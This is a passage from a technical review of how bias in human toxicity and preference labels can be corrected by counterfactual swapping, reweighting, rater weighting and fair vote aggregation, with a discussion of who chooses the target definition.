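Some evidence favours telling raters more. In an experiment by Sap and colleagues, information about dialect or race made raters more lenient. In *TIDE*, Klu and Sethi (2023) tried something similar with 298 comments from the Civil Comments archive. Some raters saw only the comment, others also saw notes identifying the group that a term referred to, and a third set saw those notes plus whether the term was neutral or pejorative. Agreement about toxicity rose by about 10% with the group notes and 14% with both kinds of note. Agreement would also rise if raters all reacted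 to the word "pejorative", so the increase doesn't necessarily mean less bias.

Garg and colleagues call information about authors a "double-edged sword", because it can help raters understand a comment but can also trigger their prejudices. Which effect matters more depends on whether the information changes what the words mean. A reclaimed slur can be friendly from one speaker and abusive from another, so researchers who want labels to reflect what the author meant have a reason to reveal who is speaking. The budget comment means the same thing whoever wrote it, so showing raters the picture can only do harm.

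The two-stage procedure from the prosecutors' pilot could help when a researcher is unsure whether to hide information about a comment's author. Raters would label the comment first without the information and then with it. If nothing else changed between the stages, the difference would show how much the information affected their labels, although some raters might stick to their first answer to appear consistent.

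### Swapping one term for another

Counterfactual substitution keeps the identity term but tries to stop it from affecting the model's output. A developer takes a training comment such as "My gay neighbour complained about the noise", changes "gay" to "straight", and requires the model to give both versions a similar score. A common version, counterfactual logit pairing, adds a penalty for any difference:

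loss = error on the labels + *λ* × |score of the original − score of the swapped version|

A larger *λ* (lambda) forces the scores closer together.

Klu and Sethi tested the penalty on Civil Comments, using three ways to create the second version of a comment. They compared how often the trained model and an ordinary model changed their verdicts between versions. Overall, the trained model did so slightly more often with all three methods, by 0.37 percentage points when they deleted terms on a short keyword list, 0.34 when they replaced terms, and 0.08 when they deleted terms found with a much larger vocabulary. For terms about homosexuality, it did so less often, by at most 0.74 points. The larger vocabulary helped, but the effects were tiny, so this experiment gives little reason to expect much from the penalty.

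Klu and Sethi had better results when they added copies of comments with the identity term swapped to the training data. Of the methods they compared, this gave the most accurate and most equal performance across groups on a set of template sentences. But a swapped comment normally keeps the original's label. If raters called a harmless comment toxic because it contained "gay", the copy with "straight" is also labelled toxic, so the model learns to treat the two groups alike partly by repeating the raters' mistake for both.

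Proxies also limit what the penalty can achieve. In a simple weighted-sum model, a very large *λ* forces the identity term's coefficient to zero, which has the same effect as deleting the term. As in the calculation with the picture and the dialect, 70% of the effect can then return through other words. The model would still pass every swap test, because each test changes only the identity term.

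Swapping also works only when both versions deserve the same score, and often they don't. "Women belong in the kitchen" repeats an old insult, while "Men belong in the kitchen" sounds more like a joke. A developer has to leave out such pairs, so someone has to judge which ones they are.

Finally, a swap measures only one kind of effect. *Which Effect of Race?* (2026) argues that an effect of race is just as well defined when other factors vary with race as when they are held equal. In its example, a prosecutor's file contains the arrestee's race, the location of the arrest and any prior record. One comparison changes only the race, while another also lets the location and record differ as they typically do between Black and White arrestees. A classifier could therefore show no effect when a developer swaps "Black" for "white" but a large one when the dialect changes too, much as Törnberg's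 models reacted weakly to names and strongly to dialect.

A swap can also correct the labels. Garg and colleagues report on a project in which GPT-3, an early large language model, rewrote tweets from African American English into a dialect associated with white users. If the rewritten tweet was labelled "non-toxic", the original received that label too. A model trained on the new labels wrongly flagged fewer tweets in African American English as toxic. Unlike deleting a feature, this method can undo some of the bias, because it adds the researcher's decision that both versions deserve the same label, which was missing from the raters' answers. It depends on GPT-3 preserving each tweet's meaning, and it corrects only labels that were too harsh.

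### Reward models that ignore a feature

Chatbot developers want reward models to disregard features such as length. Swapping is harder here because, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) notes, it is very difficult to halve a long answer without changing anything else. The paper instead requires rewards to be statistically independent of length, so that long and short answers have the same distribution of scores. It acknowledges that a reward model can meet this condition and still respond to length in individual cases.

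Making the reward independent of the unwanted feature can also remove real differences in quality. Suppose longer answers are better by 0.3 on average under the researcher's definition, because they are more complete, and raters add another 0.4 for length itself. A reward that is independent of length removes the whole 0.7, so it undervalues longer answers by 0.3.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) presents a method that separates a reward model's internal representation of an answer into factors that should determine the reward and factors that should not, such as length and style, and filters out the second kind. Any such method needs information besides the preference labels to separate the factors correctly.

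Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, get this information from a language model. Their method, Crome, does not need a list of unwanted features. The language model lists the qualities that should count, such as accuracy and relevance, and rewrites answers to make them better or worse in one of these. This produces pairs with a known winner. The researchers also take two existing answers, place them under an unrelated question and label the pair a tie. If a 600-word answer and a 200-word answer about baking bread appear under a question about tax, neither is any help, so the reward model should not prefer the longer one. The penalty for a tied pair is:

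−½ × [log *σ*(*d*) + log *σ*(−*d*)]

Here *d* is the difference between the two rewards, and the penalty is smallest when *d* is zero.

The original labels remain in the training data, so the model learns from both them and the tied pairs. Suppose longer answers win 60% of the original comparisons because of their length, which corresponds to a reward bonus of 0.4. If there are equally many tied pairs and the model treats both kinds alike, it will learn a win rate of 55%, a bonus of about 0.2, so the ties would halve the bias but not remove it. A model that can tell relevant answers from irrelevant ones might even keep the full bonus for the relevant ones.

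Crome nevertheless performed well. On the RewardBench test, one model's accuracy was 87.8% with Crome and 81.2% with ordinary training. On the safety questions, it was 87.1% and 77.5%. Srivastava and colleagues also tested Crome on answers altered in ways that should not matter, such as paraphrasing or added irrelevant text, and it did better than the alternatives on 21 of 23 kinds of change. Its accuracy still fell by about 20% on the altered answers, while a rival method's fell by about 22%, so irrelevant features still affected its results.

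These tests measure overall accuracy, not how much weight the reward model gives to length or any other feature. Crome also relies on the language model's list to define a good answer. If that model treats a confident tone as a sign of accuracy, its rewritten answers may teach the reward model to do the same. A developer could write the list instead, but the language model would still have to change one quality at a time without changing the tone.

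## Can reweighting the data correct the labels?

Reweighting, unlike masking, keeps every item and label visible in the data but makes some labels count more during training. It can correct a bias if the researcher knows how common a label should be, or has a small set of labels that follow the intended definition. Researchers can also weight raters instead of items. This changes whose definition the labels reflect, but that definition may still differ from the intended one.

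### Weights from a believed rate

Suppose raters call 60% of the comments with a certain profile picture toxic. The researcher believes the true rate is 40%, perhaps because raters call 40% of the comments without the picture toxic. To correct the labels, the researcher divides the believed rate by the observed rate:

weight on "toxic" = 0.40 / 0.60 ≈ 0.67

weight on "not toxic" = 0.60 / 0.40 = 1.5

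After reweighting, the 600 "toxic" labels among 1,000 comments with the picture count as 400 and the other 400 labels count as 600, so the weighted rate of "toxic" labels is 40%.

If the true rate was 50%, the right weights would have been 0.83 and 1.25. The original labels would then be 10 points too high, and the reweighted ones 10 points too low. Because of the identification problem, the researcher cannot determine the true rate from the labels alone.

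The same arithmetic works for preference labels. If longer answers win 60% of comparisons and the researcher believes length should make no difference, weighting their wins by 0.83 and their losses by 1.25 brings their win rate to 50%.

These weights reduce the influence of all 600 "toxic" labels by a third, not just the mistaken ones, which number at least 200 if the true rate is 40%. The correction can still help a classifier by raising its cut-off for comments with the picture. The classifier now calls such a comment toxic only if raters gave that label to more than 69% of similar comments. The correct cut-off would be 67% if raters had wrongly flagged a third of all non-toxic comments with the picture, whatever their wording.

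### Weights from a fairness condition

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, developed this idea into a general method. They assume that each item has a true probability of each label, and that raters stay as close to the true probabilities as their bias allows. (Jiang and Nachum measure closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.) For a bias that makes one label more common in a group, it follows that:

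observed odds of "toxic" = true odds × a constant for the group

Suppose the constant is 2.25, the ratio of the weights 1.5 and 0.67. A comment with a 50% true probability of being toxic would then be labelled toxic 69% of the time, and one with a 5% probability 11% of the time. The bias therefore mostly affects borderline comments, much as it does when raters all give the picture the same weight. The assumption that the constant is the same for every comment fits less well if raters count the picture only in comments that contain swearing.

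Their main theorem states that training on the biased labels with the right weights is equivalent to training on the true labels. For example, raters might call 692 of 1,000 comments toxic and 308 not toxic when the true probability of toxicity is 50%. Multiplying the toxic count by 0.67 and the non-toxic count by 1.5 gives about 462 each, which restores the 50%.

The equivalence holds for a slightly different mix of items, because the weights also make harmless comments count for more overall. Jiang and Nachum prove that, under their assumptions, a sufficiently flexible classifier still approaches the true probabilities as the data grow. But because the mix changes, a researcher cannot calculate the weights from two overall rates alone. Suppose raters call half the comments with the picture toxic 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, for an average of 60%. With weights of 0.67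 and 1.5, a model would learn probabilities of 80% and 16%, which average 48% rather than the intended 40%. To reach 40%, the two weights would have to differ by a factor of about 3.9 instead of 2.25.

Jiang and Nachum therefore find the weights by repeated training:

1. Train a classifier with equal weights on all labels.
2. Measure how far its predictions are from the required condition, such as how much more often it calls comments with the picture toxic than comments overall.
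3. Multiply that gap by a small step size and subtract the result from a coefficient *λ*, which starts at zero.
4. For comments with the picture, give "toxic" labels a weight of e^*λ*/(1 + e^*λ*) and the others a weight of 1/(1 + e^*λ*).
5. Retrain the classifier with these weights, and repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

When *λ* is zero, both weights are 0.5. When *λ* is −0.81, they are 0.31 and 0.69, the same ratio as 0.67 to 1.5.

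Reweighting leaves the labels unchanged, whereas Movva and colleagues reversed some labels to correct the Arena data. Jiang and Nachum consider keeping the original labels a legal advantage, because training on altered labels could be seen as training on falsified data.

The researcher has to know in advance that the true labels satisfy a particular fairness condition. The simplest is demographic parity, which requires the same rate of positive labels in every group. Some other conditions concern error rates, such as the share of truly toxic comments that a classifier catches in each group. Checking those requires the true labels, so Jiang and Nachum substitute the observed labels.

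They tested the method on five standard datasets. These were the results for demographic parity, where a violation of zero means that the condition holds exactly:

| What the classifier predicts | Error, unweighted | Error, weighted | Violation, unweighted | Violation, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a customer subscribes to a bank product | 9.41% | 9.63% | 0.035 | 0.006 |
| Whether a defendant reoffends | 31.49% | 35.44% | 0.205 | 0.016 |
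| Whether a community has a high crime rate | 11.62% | 30.06% | 0.421 | 0.011 |
| Whether a borrower is a bad credit risk | 24.85% | 25.15% | 0.077 | 0.014 |
| Whether a person earns over $50,000 | 14.15% | 16.51% | 0.117 | 0.004 |

The method had the lowest violation in 15 of 20 comparisons across four fairness conditions. This is good evidence that weighting can make predictions satisfy a fairness condition, but it does not establish that the weights recovered the true labels. The error rates compare predictions with the original labels, so a prediction that corrects a biased label counts as an error. In the crime data, about 30% of communities are defined as high-crime, and the weighted classifier made about as many errors as one that called every community low-crime. Whether weighting improved or ruined this classifier depends on whether the true labels satisfy the fairness condition.

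Another experiment, by Jiang and Nachum, did have true labels. They took MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and changed the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". They required the classifier to predict "2" about 10% of the time, which was the true rate. Ordinary training on the altered labels gave 88.18% accuracy, weighted training gave 96.16%, and training on the true labels gave 97.85%, so weighting recovered more than four fifths of the lost accuracy. However, the method relied on knowing the correct rate of twos, and people usually disagree about the correct rate of toxic comments.

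### When the data are biased in two ways

A researcher who knows the correct rate may still choose the wrong correction. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, analysed this mathematically with an example about hiring. The data on one group of applicants are accurate, but those on a disadvantaged group are not. Some of its qualified applicants may be missing, some may have the label "unqualified", or both. Blum and Stangl assume that the two groups really have equal shares of qualified applicants, then work out which corrections would lead to the best classifier given unlimited data:

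| Correction | Qualified applicants missing | Qualified applicants mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting to match the other group's rate | Yes | Yes | No |
| Equal opportunity | Under some conditions | Under some conditions | Under some conditions |
| Equalized odds | Under some conditions | No | No |

Equal opportunity requires a classifier to accept the same share of each group's applicants labelled "qualified". Equalized odds also requires it to accept the same share of each group's applicants labelled "unqualified". When labels are biased, a perfect classifier would violate equalized odds because it would accept the qualified applicants mislabelled "unqualified", who all belong to one group.

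Reweighting can fail when two biases offset each other in the share of applicants labelled "qualified". Suppose the disadvantaged group has 800 applicants, of whom 200 are qualified. Of the 600 unqualified applicants, 400 are missing from the data. A biased manager labels half the qualified ones "unqualified". The data then contain 400 applicants, 100 of them (25%) labelled "qualified". Since 25% is also the true rate, reweighting changes nothing, and half the qualified applicants still have the wrong label. If the manager were slightly more biased, the classifier with the fewest apparent errors would reject the whole group.

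Toxicity data can easily have both problems, because a keyword search can skew the sample of comments and raters can then mislabel some of them. A researcher who saw the expected overall rate of toxic labels could wrongly conclude that the data needed no correction.

Equal opportunity handles the combination better. In Blum and Stangl's model, it recovers the best classifier however strong the two biases are, if the disadvantaged group makes up at most a quarter of the population and the best classifier's error rate is below one third. The proof also assumes that every qualified applicant is equally likely to be mislabelled. A profile picture that mainly affects how raters label borderline comments would violate this assumption.

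Blum and Stangl reject demographic parity in all three cases. This seems too harsh for mislabelling alone. Wrong labels do not remove anyone from the data, so the best classifier would still accept equal shares of both groups, as demographic parity requires. Their objection is much stronger when applicants are missing, because the groups in the data then have different shares of qualified people.

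### Weights from a small clean set

If nobody knows a fairness condition that the true labels satisfy, a small set of trusted labels can take its place. Ren, Zeng and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Reweight Examples for Robust Deep Learning*, argue that correcting biased training data is an ill-defined problem without an unbiased set to compare with. Their method learns a weight for each training label as follows:

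1. Take a batch of training items and calculate how each label would change the model.
2. Check whether that change would reduce the model's error on the clean set.
3. Give each label a weight in proportion to how much it would help, or zero if it would do harm.
4. Update the model with these weights and continue with the next batch.

Training takes about three times as long as usual. Ren and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after corrupting 40% of the labels. In one test, a corrupted label could change to any other class, and the clean set had 1,000 images. In the other, every corrupted label changed to the same class, and the clean set had ten images per class. Accuracy on the test photographs was:

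| Training method | Changes to any class | Changes to one class |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 68.0% | 59.5% |
| Random weights | 86.1% | 69.5% |
| Ordinary training, then extra training on the clean images | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| Learned weights | 86.9% | 86.7% |

The two tests used different networks, so the columns are only roughly comparable. Random weights worked almost as well as learned ones when the mistakes had no consistent direction, probably because they stopped the network from memorising individual labels. They helped much less when the mistakes were all in the same direction. In that test, the best alternative was given the error rate for each class and also trained on the clean images, and it reached 86.0%. Learning the weights therefore gave only a modest gain over other methods that used the same clean images.

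The clean set can be very small. When Ren and colleagues varied its size, accuracy was about two points lower with only 15 images in total, and using more than 100 did not improve it further.

In CIFAR-10, a clean label means that a photograph of a ship is labelled "ship", which few people would dispute. In a toxicity dataset, someone has to label the clean set by the researcher's definition. If these labellers also count the profile picture, labels from raters who ignored it will seem to harm the model, and reweighting will reduce their influence, strengthening the bias it was supposed to remove.

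A small random set may also contain no relevant cases. If 1% of comments are borderline and have the picture, a random set of 100 comments has a 37% chance of including none of them. A researcher could instead fill the clean set with pairs of identical comments under different pictures and give both comments in each pair the same label. Those labels would directly encode the decision that the picture should not affect the label.

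Clean labels can also help correct the work of a language model that acts as a rater. In *Weighted Distillation with Unlabeled Examples* (Iliopoulos, Kontonis and colleagues, 2022), a large "teacher" model labels data for a smaller "student" model, and each label gets a weight of:

1 / (1 + *p*(*d* − 1))

Here *p* is the probability that the teacher's label is wrong. The distortion *d* is the student's error against the teacher's label divided by its error against the true label. If *p* is 0.3 and *d* is 5, the weight is about 0.45. Iliopoulos and colleagues estimate both numbers from clean examples on which the two models were about equally confident.

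Weighting labels by the teacher model's confidence works well if the teacher is less confident when it is wrong. A teacher that consistently applies an unwanted definition may be just as confident in its mistakes as in its correct labels, in which case both would get the same weight.

### Weighting raters to match a population

Survey researchers use weights to make their results better reflect the population. If a survey reaches too many women, they give each woman's answers less weight. In a 2024 position paper, Eckman and colleagues propose doing the same with raters. They warn that this can work only if researchers record the characteristics that influence both who becomes a rater and how raters label.

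Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested a simple version of reweighting. Each rater's weight is their group's share of the population divided by its share of the raters. Suppose two groups each make up half the population, but one supplies six raters and the other three. Their weights are 0.75 and 1.5, respectively. Multiplying both by 4/3 gives 1 and 2, so the researcher adds one copy of each label from the group with three raters.

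To test this, the researchers took 3,000 real tweets, with 12 people's labels for each, and used them to simulate two equally common types of rater. One type was 5 to 30 percentage points less likely than the original raters to call a tweet offensive, and the other was more likely by the same amount. They then trained models on a balanced pool, on two pools with too many lenient raters, and on a pool corrected by copying labels.

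For offensive language, models trained on the unbalanced pools gave worse probability estimates, especially when the two types differed more. Copying labels brought the estimates close to those from the balanced pool. F1, which depends only on the final yes-or-no predictions, hardly differed. For hate speech, which was rarer, copying labels had no clear benefit across all tweets, but it did improve results on tweets the original raters had disagreed about.

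The test conditions favoured the method, because the researchers knew each simulated rater's type and nothing else made raters differ systematically. Real projects usually have only demographic categories, which had no clear effect by themselves in the reanalysis by Maurer and colleagues, so matching a pool of raters to the census might change the labels very little. According to the position paper, some crowd workers also give false answers to demographic questions to protect their privacy.

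Copying labels also adds no new information. If a researcher has six labels from one group and three from the other, duplicating each of the three gives 12 labels in total, but their average is only about as precise as the average of eight independent labels.

Matching the population corrects who answered, which is useful if the target is the population's average judgement. It can increase the bias if the researcher wants to exclude a feature that the population counts:

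| Group | Weight on the profile picture | Share of raters | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger people | 0.2 | 75% | 50% |
| Older people | 0.6 | 25% | 50% |

The original raters give the picture an average weight of 0.3. Reweighting the raters to match the population raises the average to 0.4, so the labels represent the population better but move further from the researcher's target of zero. If every group gives the picture a weight with the same sign, no set of positive rater weights can bring the average to zero.

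### Combining votes under a fairness rule

Some methods apply a fairness condition while combining raters' answers, before anyone trains a model. Li, Sun and Wang (2020), in *Towards Fair Truth Discovery from Biased Crowdsourced Answers*, limited how much the rate of positive labels may differ between two groups of items. They compared correcting the raters' answers first (Pre-TD), correcting them while combining them (FairTD), and changing the combined labels afterwards (Post-TD). FairTD was the most accurate. In some settings it was also more accurate than methods with no fairness limit, because it removed some low-quality answers.

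FairTD treats each answer as the sum of the true label, the rater's bias for that group of items, and random error. It estimates the biases, corrects them for raters who exceed the limit, and gives more weight to precise raters. It repeats these steps until the combined labels meet the limit.

Lazier, Thirmuruganathan and Anahideh (2023), in *Fairness and Bias in Truth Discovery Algorithms*, examined two collections of real crowd labels. In one, each group of 20 people judged whether the same 50 defendants would reoffend, and the groups covered 1,000 defendants in total. The other contained 14,000 online comments that people had rated for toxicity. Both collections came with reference labels.

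Accurate raters often treated groups differently. Among people who judged 70% to 80% of defendants correctly, the average difference between groups in the rate of "yes" answers was 40 percentage points. Some of this was chance, since each person saw only 50 defendants, and some may reflect real differences in reoffending. Removing the raters with the largest gaps made the combined labels less accurate and left some items with no raters. More advanced ways of combining answers did not help either:

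| Method | Accuracy, defendants | Gap between groups, defendants | Accuracy, comments | Gap between groups, comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 65.8% | 16.6 points | 92% | 60.7 points |
| Dawid-Skene | 66.3% | 18.3 points | 93% | 63.6 points |
| Learning from Crowds, a related model | 66.4% | 18.4 points | 95% | 64.0 points |

Lazier and colleagues also found that training a classifier under a fairness rule did not fully remove the bias already in the combined labels. FairTD often matched or outperformed the fair training methods.

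However, a gap between groups is not necessarily a bias. For the comments, the majority vote's error rates differed between the two groups by at most 1.6 points, so most of its 60.7-point gap must have been in the reference labels too. Those labels may be correct that one group of comments is more toxic, or the people who produced them may share the raters' bias. A defendant's later record provides some outside evidence about reoffending, but no comparable event would prove a comment toxic.

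In *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) prove a limit on how large the gap between groups' label rates can become when a few raters vote, and warn that voting can accumulate a bias the raters share. For example, if each rater independently calls 55% of one group's comments toxic and 45% of the other's, a majority vote widens the 10-point gap to 15 points with three raters and 24 points with nine.

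Their correction, FairCrowd, starts from an estimated probability that each item is positive, which can be the share of positive votes. It then moves each group's cut-off by the smallest amount that keeps the gap within a chosen limit. If the groups are the same size, it might label a comment toxic above 60% in one group and above 40% in the other. If an item's probability equals the cut-off, it may choose the label at random.

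Singer and colleagues tested FairCrowd on the judgements about defendants, 5,000 comments from Civil Comments, and 50,000 social media comments rated for hate speech. FairCrowd generally outperformed Post-TD, especially under strict limits, although the two were closer on the hate speech data. With a majority vote, it did at least as well as FairTD where the researchers could compare them. FairTD did not finish within 30 hours on the two comment datasets, while FairCrowd took less than two seconds. Stricter limits usually lowered F1, but F1 stayed about the same for majority votes on defendants.

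These tests use real human labels, but they measure success by demographic parity and agreement with reference labels, and neither measure shows that raters gave an unwanted feature zero weight. Ibrahim and colleagues describe another approach, selecting raters who are both accurate and fair, but it too needs some items with known true labels.

Singer and colleagues prove that a rater who treats otherwise identical items alike can still produce a gap between groups that differ in other ways. Suppose 30% of comments with the profile picture contain a threat or insult, compared with 20% of the others. Raters who ignored the picture and labelled every comment correctly would call 30% of the first group and 20% of the second toxic. To make the rates equal, FairCrowd would have to use different cut-offs for the two groups. Two identical comments with the same votes could then receive different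 labels because of the picture, even though it had no influence on the raters.

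## Who decides which part of a rater's definition is unwanted?

In practice, the researcher or the company that pays for the labels decides. Every correction described so far needs something the raters' answers cannot supply, such as a believed rate, a fairness condition or a clean set of labels. Each of these depends on somebody's view of what should count. The choice matters because the same weight can be an error under one target and a legitimate view under another.

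### One slur, three targets

Suppose someone greets a friend online with a slur for the group they both belong to. Six of ten raters give the word a weight of 1 towards toxicity, whoever uses it. The other four, who belong to the group, give it a weight of 0.1. The average weight is 0.64.

In earlier examples the target weight was zero, but a researcher can choose any number. The bias then depends on the difference:

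bias = *X*ᵤ × (mean weight − target weight)

If the word is present at strength 1, the same ten raters produce three different biases:

| What the labels should record | Target weight | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| How the average rater reacts | 0.64 | 0 |
| How members of the group read the greeting | 0.1 | +0.54 |
| Whether the post breaks a rule that bans the word for everyone | 1 | −0.36 |

These labels would be much too harsh for a site trying to protect friendly uses of the word and too lenient for a site that bans it.

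*Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) notes that whether a slur is harmful sometimes depends on who wrote it. The author's identity can therefore matter here, unlike in the budget comment. A site that ignores identity treats identical words the same way, but it must either remove friendly uses of a slur or leave hostile ones up.

*IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* measured how much an author's group membership affects judgements of hate speech. The researchers chose 100 texts for each of three slurs, one aimed at Black people, one at LGBTQ people and one at women. For each set, six to nine members of the targeted group decided twice whether a moderation system should report each text as hate speech, first supposing that the author belonged to the group and then that the author did not.

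For the slurs against Black and LGBTQ people, raters tended to want fewer texts reported when they assumed the author belonged to the targeted group. The researchers compared the share of raters who wanted a text reported with its "identity attack" score from Perspective API. For the anti-Black slur, the average gap between the two was 0.14 if the author was an outsider and 0.42 if the author was a member of the group. The API receives only the text, so the same scores could be fairly accurate or badly wrong, depending on who wrote it.

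Asking members of the group does not produce a single target either. When raters assumed the author was a member, their agreement about reporting was only 0.17 to 0.20 on Krippendorff's *α*. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the slur against gay men, and saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. The study shows that people from the same community can apply quite different definitions. With so few raters, all recruited through networks for AI researchers, it cannot establish what any community thinks.

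*Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses a reclaimed slur as an example of ambiguous input, which lacks information that a rater needs. Polyphonic input is clear but open to several valid views. Everyone understands "I hate boomers", for instance, but people disagree about whether boomers can be a target of hate speech. Context can resolve ambiguity but not polyphony. The slurs seem to involve both, since raters still disagreed when told which group to assume the author belonged to.

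### The case for keeping disagreement

Perspectivism is the view that disagreement between raters is information researchers should keep. *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) distinguishes a weak form, which may weight raters unequally but still produces one label, from a strong form, which models the full distribution of answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of more than 110 works, adds that majority voting is especially doubtful when true experts may be outnumbered.

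In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, Santosh and Plank (2025) argue that preserving disagreement is an end in itself (*Selbstzweck*). They separate legitimate variation from errors such as misreading the instructions or clicking the wrong button. They cite a study of two preference datasets in which more than 30% of examples contained disagreement, and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. If that is typical, a developer who keeps only the winning answer mostly discards real differences of opinion.

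Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) reviewed 346 papers on labelling from 2020 to 2025 in *The Consensus Trap*. They criticise the "noisy sensor" fallacy, in which researchers treat people as faulty instruments and remove their disagreements as errors. One system they discuss lets a developer choose the make-up of a simulated jury, and changing the jury altered 14% of toxicity classifications. They also report that workers who fear losing pay may hide their own views and guess what the client wants, so high agreement can reflect pressure.

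The review identifies themes but does not estimate how common each problem is. The 14% figure is good evidence that outcomes depend on who judges, but it cannot show which jury was right. It does support the perspectivists' best argument, that the researcher is one more person with a definition. A researcher who sets a feature's weight to zero overrules every rater who gave it weight, including any who understood the item better. Anyone who sees only the final labels cannot tell that this happened.

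### The case for one stated rule

The opposing argument is that some influences should not affect a label, however many raters share them. If 40% of raters count an author's apparent race towards toxicity, the site has no reason to give their view 40% of the weight. Narimanzadeh and colleagues expect researchers to exclude such features more often as they recognise that unfair influences pass from labels into models.

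Perspectivism has no easy way to exclude prejudiced ratings. A rater who marks down Black authors may have read the instructions, clicked the intended button and reported a sincere view. None of the errors that Xu and colleagues list applies to this rater. They do say that a label is an error if the rater had an invalid reason for it, which could cover prejudice, but somebody has to decide which reasons are invalid.

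Khurana and colleagues accept that some inputs have one valid answer and that representing every perspective is not always a priority. They describe an input as having a single perspective when raters are unanimous. Unanimity is a poor test here, because raters can all give weight to the same unwanted feature.

Perspectivists can reply that researchers can keep a label without acting on it. A researcher who stores only majority labels may never discover that a large minority reacted to the profile picture. Anyone who wants to exclude prejudice therefore needs the individual answers that perspectivists want to keep.

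A site must either remove a comment or leave it up, so it also needs a rule with one stated meaning. A commenter who learns only that 40% of raters found a comment toxic does not know what the site allows. Fleisig and colleagues acknowledge that models usually give a single output even when they learn from diverse opinions. Researchers have few ways to judge that output except by comparing it with an aggregated label.

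Xu and colleagues answer with the example of a court, which issues one binding ruling but records dissents. This is a good model for accountability, because later courts and critics can use the dissents. But the example also supports the other side, because the law limits which considerations judges may rely on. A judge's prejudice against a party can be grounds for overturning a ruling, and courts don't preserve it as another perspective.

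Perspectivist proposals often involve choosing a target too. *The Consensus Trap* recommends giving experts from the relevant community a final veto over automated labels. This is reasonable if the labels should reflect the judgement of the people most affected, but it prioritises one group's definition. The raters in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* might also have used such a veto in conflicting ways.

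The case for exclusion is much stronger for the budget comment than for the reclaimed slur. With the slur, a rule that ignores who is speaking discards information that many members of the group consider essential.

### Putting the choice to a vote

A researcher could ask people which features should count instead of deciding alone. Lerner, Dorner and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Whose Preferences?*. They showed 1,000 people pairs of similar, often toxic comments that referred to different groups, such as women in one and men in the other, and asked whether it would be unfair to delete one comment but not the other. In effect, participants were deciding whether the group mentioned should affect moderation.

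The answers varied with people's politics, age and education. Independents had 0.81 times the odds of Democrats of accepting unequal treatment, and people with only a high school education had 0.79 times the odds of those with a bachelor's degree. The odds of accepting unequal treatment were also 0.68 times as high for pairs of comments that differed in gender as for pairs that differed in race. The researchers had chosen 1,500 pairs that divided earlier raters, so people probably agree more about ordinary comments.

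Lerner and colleagues then compared two ways of combining such answers, using people's guesses about what the average American would say. The first used one classifier that gave every label equal weight. The second trained a separate classifier for each demographic group and gave each classifier one vote. The second method predicted significantly better for 9 of 24 combinations of gender, race, age and politics, and significantly worse for none. So if people vote on the target, someone still has to choose how to weight their votes.

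### Can statistics choose between one truth and many?

Chew and colleagues developed a statistical test of whether raters are measuring one shared truth or expressing several individual ones. Their model, as described earlier, traces errors in a label to the item's difficulty, the rater's stable tendencies and the occasion. If there is one shared truth, every item has a single true value *μ*. If truths are individual, each rater has a personal true value for the item:

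personal truth = *μ* + *δ*

The term *δ* is the rater's stable interpretation of that item. The three kinds of error remain because raters can fail to express their own view. For example, a rater who considers sarcasm offensive may regularly fail to notice it.

The researchers applied this to VariErr NLI, a dataset of 500 sentence pairs. Four people decided whether the second sentence in each pair followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their answers. Two months later, they reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

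Chew and colleagues defined an error in two ways. Under the shared truth, a label was wrong if it differed from the one whose explanations received the most approvals. Under individual truths, it was wrong if the rater later rejected their own explanation. The table gives the standard deviation from each source, on the scale of log odds:

| Source of variation | Shared truth | Individual truths |
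|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.74 | 0.05 |
| Raters | 0.30 | 1.19 |
| Trials | 0.22 | Not estimated |

Differences between items mattered most under the shared truth, while under individual truths it was differences between raters. Ambiguous items, for which the reviewers had accepted more than one label, had about nine times the odds of an error as unambiguous items under the shared truth, but only 0.68 times the odds under individual truths. Raters often disagreed with the group on these items but stood by their answers. Sentence length, shared words and other features of the text explained little.

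Some of these figures are less informative than they seem. The ninefold increase is partly a product of the method, because the researchers used the same reviews to identify both the ambiguous items and the correct labels. For the "trials", the researchers scored each label twice, once by itself and once with its explanation, rather than collecting repeated labels, so the 0.22 is weak evidence about tiredness or distraction.

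To choose between the two views, Chew and colleagues modelled whether a reviewer approved a label:

log odds of approval = constant + labeller + reviewer + item + labeller–reviewer pair

If there is one shared truth, most of the variation should come from items, because some are hard for everyone. If truths are individual, they expected the labeller and pair terms to vary much more than the item term. A large pair term means that certain people consistently accept or reject each other's reasoning. The results were:

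| Source | Variance | Share of the four |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 | 49% |
| Item | 0.94 | 40% |
| Labeller–reviewer pair | 0.23 | 10% |
| Labeller | 0.02 | 1% |

Chew and colleagues conclude that individual truths describe the data better, but the evidence for this is weak. The labeller and pair terms total 0.25, far below the 0.94 for items, which is the reverse of the pattern Chew and colleagues expected. Their conclusion relies heavily on the reviewer term, which measures how readily each reviewer approves anyone's label. Reviewers could differ on this because some are stricter than others, not because they disagree about what counts.

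The pair term may also be inflated because in four of the 16 pairs people reviewed their own labels, and people may favour their own reasoning. Four people are also very few for estimating how much raters vary. Chew and colleagues call the diagnostic "evidence toward, not a proof of" genuine variation, and note that two raters may agree because they share a mental shortcut or had the same training.

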